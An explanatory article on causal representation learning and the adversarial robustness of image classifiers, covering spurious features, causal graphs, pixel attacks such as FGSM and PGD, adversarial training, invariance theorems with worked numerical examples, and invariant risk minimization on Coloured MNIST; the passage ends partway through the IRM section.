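# Causal representation learning and the robustness of vision models to attack

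## Causal features, spurious features and adversarial attacks

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recover, from raw data such as the pixels of a photograph, the variables that produced the data and the causal relations among them. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Both are studied in image classification, where a neural network assigns each picture a label such as "cow" or "camel". These networks misjudge familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, and they change their answers when an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Some researchers suspect that both failures occur because a network learns whatever regularities predict the label in its training data, even if they have nothing to do with the object. If so, a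 network that used only the features that determine the label should resist both.

### A cow on grass

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

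Something close to this thought experiment happens in practice. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial recognition service. It labelled cows on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. For a third picture, also by the sea, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

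Three photographs are weak evidence, so they also ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. They trained a network on animals at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine locations it had never seen. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap between old and new locations shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 11, which suggests that the background causes a good part of the extra error at new locations. It is probably not the only cause, since lighting and camera type also vary between locations, and cropping itself helps by making the animal larger in the picture. *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife classifier on the same images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through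 Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points to evidence that even models with billions of parameters still learn features irrelevant to the task.

The shape of the cow is a causal feature, also called content, because it determines the label in the causal graph that the researcher assumes. The grass is a spurious feature, also called style or nuisance. It correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, so the correlation can break. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

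The definition of a non-robust feature comes from a different line of work, on deliberate attacks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, take a feature to be any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the image is, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data,

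$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

and it is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted ones,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition even at $\gamma = 0$ is non-robust. It correlates with the label on ordinary test images, but an attacker can reverse that correlation.

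This definition does not refer to a causal graph, and the definition of a spurious feature does not refer to perturbations, so a feature can be non-robust without being spurious. Fine fur texture is an example. Suppose that the hair of a cow's coat makes one pixel brighter than its neighbour by 3 levels on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, that a camel's coat shows the opposite pattern, and that the network measures this difference. An attacker who may change every pixel by at most 8 levels can darken the brighter pixel by 8 and brighten the darker one by 8. This changes the difference from $+3$ to $-13$, which indicates a camel. The texture is still not spurious, because it is part of the cow and remains when the cow is photographed on a beach.

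Suppose the network now judges the background by how far the average green value exceeds the average red value, and that this difference is 40 levels on a large meadow. The same attacker can subtract 8 from the green and add 8 to the red, which leaves a difference of 24, so the network still recognizes a meadow. A large grass background is therefore a robust feature even though it is spurious.

The figures are invented, but they show that how easily a feature can be reversed depends on the size of its signal, while whether it is spurious depends on its place in the causal graph. Some features, such as the fine texture of grass blades, are both spurious and easy to reverse. If a network learned to ignore grass, an attacker could no longer exploit that texture but could still exploit the coat. How much of a real attacker's success comes from spurious features is an empirical question, and Ilyas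 and colleagues' experiment with deliberately mislabelled images is relevant to it. They also acknowledge that attacks may have sources other than non-robust features.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, a long review of the field, write each variable as the output of a mechanism,

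$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ in the graph (its "parents") and $U_i$ for independent noise that covers everything the graph leaves out.

A plausible causal graph for the cow photographs has arrows from the place where the photographer stood to both the animal and the background, and from both of those to the image. Farmland makes cows and grass likely, while desert makes camels and sand likely. The place is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. Data alone may not reveal a confounder. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of the correlation between storks and human births, which would look the same whether storks brought babies, babies attracted storks, or economic development affected both.

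An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. The notation $do(S = s)$ means that someone fixes $S$ at the value $s$ and thereby cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. Take a collection in which half the photographs come from farmland and half from desert. On farmland 90% of the animals are cows and, independently, 90% of the backgrounds are grass; in the desert both figures are 10%. Among the photographs that happen to show sand, only 18% contain a cow:

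$$P(\text{cow} \mid \text{sand}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.5} = 0.18.$$

If an editor instead pastes sand behind every animal, the share of cows does not change, so $P(\text{cow} \mid do(\text{sand})) = 0.5$. A network that learned the first probability will guess poorly on the edited pictures.

Interventions can also be softer, changing how a variable arises without fixing its value. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one set of cow photographs with green pasture in 80% of cases and another, from a different country, with 90%. Each set is an environment, meaning a data source with its own distribution of spurious features but the same causal relation between animal and label. The relation between cow shape and label is invariant, or the same in both sets, while the relation between grass and label changes. Shuffling the two sets together before training,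 as is usual, discards this evidence about which feature is causal.

### Does the image cause the label?

The graph above does not yet include the label, and researchers disagree about where it belongs. On one view, the class of the object causes the image. A writer has a digit in mind before producing the ink, so a classifier that infers the digit from the ink works backwards from effect to cause. This is called anticausal learning. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most machine learning tasks are anticausal. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) offers some statistical support, using a method for detecting causal direction from data to show a consistent link between the features of objects and anticausal features.

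The opposing view is that the pixels cause the label, because most datasets are made by showing pictures to annotators and recording their answers. A character in the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper argues this, and adds that the rule from image to label should be nearly the same everywhere. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) supports the same view.

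Unlabelled data provide one argument for the anticausal view, on which the class causes the image. Write the joint distribution of images $X$ and labels $Y$ as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$. If the image instead causes the label, and if causal mechanisms carry no information about their inputs, then $P(X)$ carries no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, and extra unlabelled photographs should not help a classifier. If the class causes the image, they can help, since photographs of cows and camels will tend to form separate clusters. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that many experiments with unlabelled images favour the anticausal view. The paper adopts a third graph, in which hidden factors cause both the image and the label. Its objection to the causal view is that learned classifiers are unstable across domains and easy to attack. That objection seems weak, because the instability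 may be a defect of the trained network and need not belong to the human judgement it imitates.

Much of the dispute can be resolved by specifying what "the label" refers to. The species of the animal affects the photograph, and the photograph affects what the annotator writes down. The task is therefore anticausal if the label means the species and causal if it means the annotation. When annotators rarely err, the annotation is a good stand-in for the species, so unlabelled pictures can help even on a dataset that people labelled by eye. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) accordingly defines the direction by how the data were collected. Real datasets can be more complicated than any of these graphs. The biologists who labelled Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images looked at neighbouring frames whenever one frame was too hard to read, so some labels depend on information that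 the image does not contain. The choice of graph still matters because it determines which features a causal defence treats as causal.

### What causal representation learning recovers

In economics or medicine, the variables of a causal graph are usually given, such as income, dose or blood pressure. A photograph supplies only pixels, which are not thought to cause one another. Schölkopf and colleagues model the image as $X = G(S_1, \dots, S_n)$, where the $S_i$ are the causal variables (for the cow, these are species, pose, lighting and ground) and $G$ is an unknown nonlinear function that mixes them into pixels. The task is to recover the $S_i$ and the mechanisms that link them, given only $X$ and perhaps some labels. The approach relies on the assumption that an intervention in the world usually alters few mechanisms at once. For example, when the sun comes out, every pixel changes, but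 lighting is the only causal variable that does.

A single pool of images does not uniquely determine the causal variables, because infinitely many sets of variables fit the data equally well. Choosing among them requires something more, such as several environments, observed interventions, or assumptions about the form of $G$. Full recovery is often unrealistic, so most defences in this field aim only to split the representation (the list of numbers that the network computes from the image) into one part for content and another for style.

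### Attacks on pixels

Researchers can probe a classifier by editing a picture until the answer changes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two outcomes. If the edit changes something recognisable, it reveals what the network relies on. For example, if swapping grass for sand changes the answer from "cow" to "camel", the network has learned a spurious feature. If the edit is a barely visible pattern that resembles noise, the result is an adversarial example.

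In the standard adversarial attack, the attacker may add to the image any perturbation $\delta$ whose entries all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, a condition written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The bound $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each colour value of a pixel can change by up to about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget.

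The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step. It computes how the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Each shift is tiny, but a photograph has many thousands of values and the shifts all push the loss the same way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method aims at speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

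Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient for each one and projecting the image back into the perturbation budget afterward. It usually finds more damaging perturbations than FGSM.

AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically; FAB, which searches for a nearby point across the decision boundary; and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores its entries with AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as covering more than 120 defences.

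### Adversarial training and TRADES

The standard defence builds the attack into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the training loop runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images instead of the originals.

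PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though isolated perturbations with much higher loss could still exist. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks. The training objective includes no causal graph, so adversarial training penalises reliance on fine detail in both the cow's coat and the grass, but not reliance on the broad green of the meadow.

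TRADES, the method of *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error counts the images that the network already gets wrong. Boundary error counts those it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation carries them across. The loss has a term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), slightly simplified, the objective is

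$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term penalizes wrong predictions on the clean image. The second penalizes differences between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images. It does not use the label, so it does not penalize a wrong prediction that is the same on both images. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to consistency and less to accuracy on clean images.

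### Three games called "minimax"

Adversarial training is a form of minimax training, which minimises the loss under the worst choice an opponent can make. Work on causal robustness uses "minimax" for at least three games, which protect against different things because the opponent controls something different in each.

In the first game, the opponent picks the environment $e$, and the learner minimises $\max_{e} R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of the predictor $f$ in environment $e$. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which sorts the training images into groups by label and spurious attribute, such as "cow on sand", and minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss. The opponent can choose to score the network only on cows on sand, but it cannot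 change the images. It can also choose only among environments in the training data. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that if these do not cover the possible environments, the additional error can be arbitrarily large.

The attack used in adversarial training perturbs the pixels of each image separately, based on the current network, and can exploit patterns that never occur in natural photographs. It cannot change the background from a meadow to a beach, because that would exceed the perturbation limit many times over.

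There is also an opponent that never sees the image. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) a second network receives the representation and tries to guess which domain, or data source, the image came from. With $L_c$ for the loss on the labels and $L_d$ for the loss of the domain guesser, the game is

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_c} \; \max_{\theta_d} \; L_c(\theta_f, \theta_c) - \lambda L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d),$$

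where $\theta_f$ are the parameters that produce the representation, $\theta_c$ those of the label classifier, $\theta_d$ those of the guesser, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, explains the device that makes this easy to train: a layer that leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. Whatever helps the guesser thereby drives the representation to hide it.

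Training a model to hide the domain can remove causal features. If cows are more common in one country than in another, a good measure of cow shape has a different distribution in each. The domain classifier can then use it to tell the countries apart, so training pushes the model to discard it. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection to methods that match feature distributions across environments. Beery and colleagues tried a version of domain-adversarial training with several domains on the camera-trap images and saw no improvement over their baseline.

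### The hypothesis that links causal models to attacks

Schölkopf and colleagues use one definition of robustness for both natural shifts and pixel attacks, a low worst-case loss over a set of distributions that interventions on a causal graph can produce. They treat adversarial training as the case in which that set contains an adversary's attacks. They hypothesize that if the image causes the label, adversarial examples "should be harder to find" for a predictor that approximates the annotator's way of classifying. Under that assumption, the annotator's way of classifying is one of the mechanisms in the graph, and a mechanism by definition stays valid under every intervention that the causal model allows.

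They expect this but do not prove it, and cite two defences as support. Analysis by synthesis models how each class produces images and picks the class that best explains the input image. The other defence passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, before classifying the result. Kilbertus and colleagues argue for a similar approach, in which a fast anticausal network proposes a label such as "cow" and a causal model of how cows produce images then checks it, so a perturbation would have to fool both.

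This evidence fits the hypothesis only loosely. Analysis by synthesis models how the class produces the image, whereas the argument assumed that the image causes the label. The word "approximates" is also a problem, because an attack can still exploit the imperfections of the approximation, as Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The mechanism itself is robust, since annotators still see a cow after a change of 8/255. But the network learns that mechanism from ordinary photographs, and agreeing closely with annotators on those does not limit how far it can diverge from them on the perturbed images an attacker chooses.

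## A two-feature example: when ignoring the spurious feature is the safest choice

The hypothesis that causal predictors resist attack resembles a theorem about changes in the data distribution. In the theorem, an opponent chooses the distribution that the test examples come from. If the opponent can change the non-causal features without limit, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the one that uses only the causes of the target.

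Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version for a numerical target $Y$. They assume that some subset of the features, written here as $X_{\text{inv}}$, has the same relation to $Y$ in every environment:

$$Y = \alpha^\top X_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon,$$

where the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of $X_{\text{inv}}$ and always has the same distribution. The predictor $\alpha^\top X_{\text{inv}}$ then minimises the worst-case mean squared error

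$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains, up to a technical condition, every distribution that preserves the relation between $X_{\text{inv}}$ and $Y$. The opponent may do anything it likes to the remaining features. An appendix extends the result to nonlinear relations. Researchers can test the assumption across their training environments but not for the environment where they will use the predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues admit this, and doubt that anyone can prove much about an unseen environment without an assumption of this type.

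The direct causes of $Y$ form such a subset as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) specifies that the environment must not act directly on $Y$ or change the mechanism that produces $Y$ from its causes. He traces the idea that causal structure implies invariance back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

On the anticausal view, none of the picture's features cause the label, so a predictor restricted to causes would have to ignore the picture. Cow shape can still qualify under the wider condition of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which requires invariance rather than causation. If the share of cows and the way cows look both stay the same, then by Bayes' rule so does the probability of "cow" given the shape. If the share of cows changes, that probability changes too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

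### The theorem in numbers

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, though Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model much like it. Let $C$, $U$ and $N$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y = C + U, \qquad S = Y + N.$$

$C$ is the causal feature, $S$ is the spurious one, and $U$ is everything that affects the target $Y$ but isn't included in $C$. The predictor takes $C$ and $S$ as inputs. $S$ is an effect of $Y$, unlike the grass behind a cow, but as with the grass, the opponent can change $S$ without changing how $Y$ arises from $C$.

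Least squares, the ordinary method that minimises the mean squared error on the training data, uses both features. The difference $S - C$ equals $U + N$, and on average half of it is $U$, so the best prediction is

$$C + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - C) = \tfrac{1}{2}(C + S).$$

Its error is $(U - N)/2$, with a mean square of 0.5. The causal predictor, $C$, misses all of $U$ and has a mean squared error of 1. Using $S$ therefore halves the mean squared error as long as $S$ behaves as it did in training.

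Suppose the opponent reverses the correlation, so that $S = -Y + N$. The least-squares error becomes $C + \tfrac{3}{2}U - \tfrac{1}{2}N$, with a mean square of $1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5$. If the opponent instead sets $S$ to a fixed value $s$, the mean squared error is $1.25 + s^2/4$, which grows without limit as $|s|$ increases. The causal predictor's mean squared error is 1 in both cases.

No other predictor can guarantee an error below 1. If the opponent fixes $S$ at 0, only $C$ is informative, and $C$ is independent of $U$, so every predictor has an error of at least 1. The causal predictor has an error of exactly 1 under every intervention on $S$.

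This argument needs only one intervention, and a mild one, since 0 is the most ordinary value $S$ can take. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove the general statement. Let $f$ be the causal function, $g$ any rival predictor and $\xi$ the noise in $Y$ (here $U$). Under an intervention $i$ on the features,

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y - g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(f - g)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\xi^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f - g)\big].$$

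Another function can beat the causal function only when the last term is negative, which happens when that function uses a feature to predict the noise. On the example's training data, the three terms for least squares are 0.5, 1 and −1. An intervention that makes the features independent of the noise removes the last term. If the opponent can make even one such intervention, the causal function is a minimax solution, though there may be others. The opponent's strength matters for interventions that shift $S$ but leave it correlated with $Y$.

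The causal predictor can also have the lower average error. If the correlation between $S$ and $Y$ reverses in a fraction $p$ of future cases, least squares has an average error of $0.5 + 3p$, which exceeds the causal predictor's error of 1 when $p$ is above one sixth. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for environments in which the strength of the link between $Y$ and its effect varies randomly around zero. In that setting, least squares on the pooled training data never has a lower expected error than the invariant predictor. If the strength varies around some other value, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to have the lower expected error only when the variation is large enough.

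Neural networks can fail in the same way as least squares, even when the spurious feature adds no information. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained a small network on points in a plane whose positions encode two binary variables, $A$ and its effect $B$. $B$ equalled $A$ in 39,600 training points and was set at random in another 400. The network predicted $A$ with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but 58.56% when $B$ was random, which is about the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. A point's position determines $A$ exactly, so the network did not need $B$, but the boundary between the values of $B$ is simpler. Giving the 400 points more weight raised accuracy with random $B$ to 68.65% but lowered accuracy on ordinary data to 93.24%.

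### An opponent with a limited budget

Few real changes are unlimited. Suppose the opponent can only add a constant $v$ to $S$, with $|v| \le k$, so that $S = Y + N + v$. A predictor $aC + bS$ then has a worst-case error of

$$(1 - a - b)^2 + (1 - b)^2 + b^2 + k^2 b^2.$$

The minimum lies at $b = 1/(2 + k^2)$ and $a = 1 - b$. For $k = 1$ this gives $\tfrac{2}{3}C + \tfrac{1}{3}S$, with an error of 2/3.

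| Largest shift of $S$ | Minimax predictor | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(C+S)$ | Error of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\tfrac{1}{2}C + \tfrac{1}{2}S$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | $\tfrac{2}{3}C + \tfrac{1}{3}S$ | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | $\tfrac{5}{6}C + \tfrac{1}{6}S$ | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 3 | $\tfrac{10}{11}C + \tfrac{1}{11}S$ | 0.91 | 2.75 | 1 |
| no limit | $C$ | 1 | no limit | 1 |

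The best predictor against any limited shift gives the spurious feature some weight. Even plain least squares beats the causal predictor until the shift exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Anchor regression generalises this compromise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from the observation that causal coefficients are optimal against arbitrarily strong interventions but can predict poorly when the changes are moderate. Their method needs an anchor $A$, an observed variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the location or the experimental batch that a data point came from. Write $R = Y - X^\top b$ for the prediction error of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, and $P_A R$ for the part of that error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses $b$ to minimise

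$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - P_A R)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A R)^2\big].$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method reduces to least squares. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalises errors that vary systematically with the anchor. As $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the solution approaches the instrumental variables solution, which recovers the causal coefficients under further assumptions.

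The main theorem equates this penalised error, measured on training data alone, with a worst-case error on shifted data. The shifts follow the directions in which the anchor already moves the training data, and $\gamma$ limits their squared size relative to the anchor's effect. In the two-feature example, suppose half of the training data comes from a place where $S$ is 1 higher and half from a place where it is 1 lower, so that $S = Y + N + A$ with $A = \pm 1$. The penalised error is then the worst-case expression above with $\gamma$ in place of $k^2$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ protects against shifts of up to 1, and $\gamma = 4$ against shifts of up to 2.

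To choose $\gamma$, Bühlmann suggests either deciding in advance how much change to expect, or leaving out whole environments during training and checking the worst error on them. The predictor built for shifts of up to 1 has an error of $(5 + r^2)/9$ when the true shift is $r$, so it beats the causal predictor for shifts below 2, but at a shift of 3 its error is 1.56. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax predictor is never worse than the causal one if the real interventions fall within the set it was built for, but may be worse if they do not. The causal predictor has the advantage of not requiring a correct guess about the opponent's strength.

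### An opponent that can reach the causal feature

So far the opponent has acted only on $S$. The theorem also covers changes to $C$ itself, because $Y$ would change along with $C$ and the causal predictor's only error would still be $U$. In a pixel attack, however, the attacker changes the measurement of $C$, for instance the pixels that show the cow's outline, while the animal and its label stay the same. The relation between the measured causal feature and the label no longer holds, so the theorem's main assumption fails.

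Suppose the opponent can shift the measurements of both $C$ and $S$ by up to 1. Shifting both by 1 in the same direction moves the least-squares prediction by 1, and its error rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The causal prediction also moves by 1, so its error rises from 1 to 2. Ignoring $S$ doesn't protect the causal predictor here, because it puts a weight of 1 on $C$, which the opponent can shift by the full amount.

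These figures assume the same shift for every example, and anchor regression also requires the shift to be independent of the noise. A pixel attacker knows the label and chooses a perturbation for each image, so it can always make the prediction's existing error larger. Against this attacker, with the same limit of 1, the errors are about 2.63 for least squares and 3.60 for the causal predictor.

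The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error under a common shift of up to 1 in both measurements is $\tfrac{1}{2}S$, with an error of 1. It does not use the causal feature $C$. This is partly because of the chosen numbers, which make $S$ alone a better predictor of $Y$ than $C$ alone. With less variance in $U$, the minimax predictor would keep some of $C$. But the example still refutes the general claim that removing spurious features always improves robustness when the attacker can shift every feature.

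Rothenhäusler and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which random measurement errors affect every feature. If each measurement error has mean zero and variance at most $\gamma$, and is unrelated to the data and to the other measurement errors, the worst-case prediction error of a linear predictor is its ordinary prediction error plus $\gamma \sum_k b_k^2$. This is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method for keeping coefficients small. It depends only on the size of the coefficients, not on whether the features are causal or spurious. With measurement errors of variance 1 on both features, least squares has a prediction error of 1 and the causal predictor has a prediction error of 2.

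In the remaining case, the image causes the label. The true causal function then stays correct under attack, but the network has to learn it from ordinary photographs. When interventions take the features beyond the range seen in training, Christiansen and colleagues need an assumption about how the function extrapolates, for example that it continues in a straight line. They show that some such assumption is necessary if the class of functions is flexible enough. Attacked images probably lie outside the range of natural photographs, and nobody has such an extrapolation rule for deep networks. Christiansen and colleagues regard data augmentation, which adds rotated, cropped or recoloured images to the training set, as a way to widen the range. Adversarial training arguably widens it to include attacked images.

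### When the environment changes the label itself

The theorem also assumes that the environment does not act on $Y$ directly. If a new environment does so by raising $U$ by $t$, the causal predictor does not adjust for the shift, and its error becomes $1 + t^2$. The spurious feature rises along with $Y$, so least squares picks up half of the change and its error is only $0.5 + t^2/4$. At $t = 2$ the errors are 5 and 1.5. In a model where an intervention shifts a hidden confounder, Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise found that predicting from the direct causal effect did worse than least squares at every intervention strength they plotted.

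Two papers from 2026 try to relax full invariance for such cases. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give the example of hospitals that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays by different criteria. The same lungs may then receive different labels, and in general no representation of the X-ray can make the label independent of the hospital. Their model adds to each prediction a random offset for the environment, $\gamma_e$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance learned from the data. For a patient at a new hospital, the model averages over the possible offsets:

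$$q(y \mid x) = \int q(y \mid x, \gamma)\, \phi_\sigma(\gamma)\, d\gamma,$$

where $\phi_\sigma$ is the density of the offset. During training, the offset can absorb differences between hospitals that the network would otherwise have to explain through features of the image.

The new model was tested on simulated data in which the environment shifts the target directly and a second feature gives a noisy indication of that shift. When the shift had the form the model assumes, the model's average error nearly matched the lowest possible. Invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, did much worse as the direct effect grew. The new model also came closest to the best possible accuracy on digits whose colour affected the label to a varying degree.

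The evidence from real molecules is harder to interpret. Slavutsky and Blei report the highest accuracy on all four laboratory screening tasks, for example 86.6% against 72.8% for the best competitor on one of them. But on two tasks, their method's accuracy was identical across repetitions to three decimal places. A model that always predicted the more common class would produce the same pattern, so these scores may be weak evidence of the representation's quality. Also, unlike the theorem, the method is meant to achieve a low average error over environments like those in training, and it offers no guarantee against an opponent who picks the worst one.

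Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, keep part of the invariance requirement. They look for a set of features for which the probability of the label splits as

$$P(Y^e = y \mid X^e = x) = \rho_y\big(x, \psi^e(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so we can estimate it from labelled training data. The function $\psi^e$ varies with the environment but does not depend on the label, so unlabelled images from the new environment are enough to estimate it.

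A feature that the label causes can make this possible if the label always produces it in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among animals of a given appearance, some measurement averages 10 for cows and 2 for camels in every country. In a new country, nobody has labelled any animals, but the measurement averages 4 among animals of that appearance. If $p$ is the share of cows among them, then $10p + 2(1 - p) = 4$, so $p = 0.25$. The method can recover this share even if it differs between countries, whereas a fully invariant predictor would fail. Goddard and Xiang report that their algorithm outperformed the standard and invariant methods they compared it with, both in simulations and on data from a laboratory light tunnel with controllable settings.

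The useful feature here is an effect of the label, like $S$ in the two-feature example, so a predictor restricted to causes would have discarded it. Such a feature is worth keeping if its link to the label is more stable than the mechanism that produces the label, which may not be true when there is an attacker. If someone could raise the measurement by 2 on every animal in the new country, the average would be 6 and the estimated share of cows would double to 0.5.

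## Coloured digits: learning invariance from several environments

In the two-feature example, the learner receives $C$ and $S$ as separate numbers and can drop $S$ by giving it a weight of zero. An image mixes both into the same pixels, so a network has to find the causal feature before relying on it. Arjovsky and colleagues built a small test of this, Coloured MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits.

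The digits 0 to 4 are labelled class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 class 1, then each label is flipped with probability 0.25. Each digit is coloured red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but the colour is swapped with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same data, each training environment has 30,000 images and the test environment has 10,000.

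The digit's shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. Like $S$ in the earlier example, colour is an effect of the label and predicts the label well until someone changes how colour is generated.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
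|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

Predicting from colour alone would give 85% accuracy on the pooled training images and 10% on the test images. The ordinary network's 17.1% test accuracy suggests that it relies mostly on colour. Its 87.4% training accuracy probably includes some memorised label flips, because colour is the stronger clue in both training environments, so no general rule can beat 85%. IRM comes within about 6 points of the network trained without colour, although the only extra information it received was which of the two training environments each image came from, not which feature was spurious.

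### How invariant risk minimization works

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

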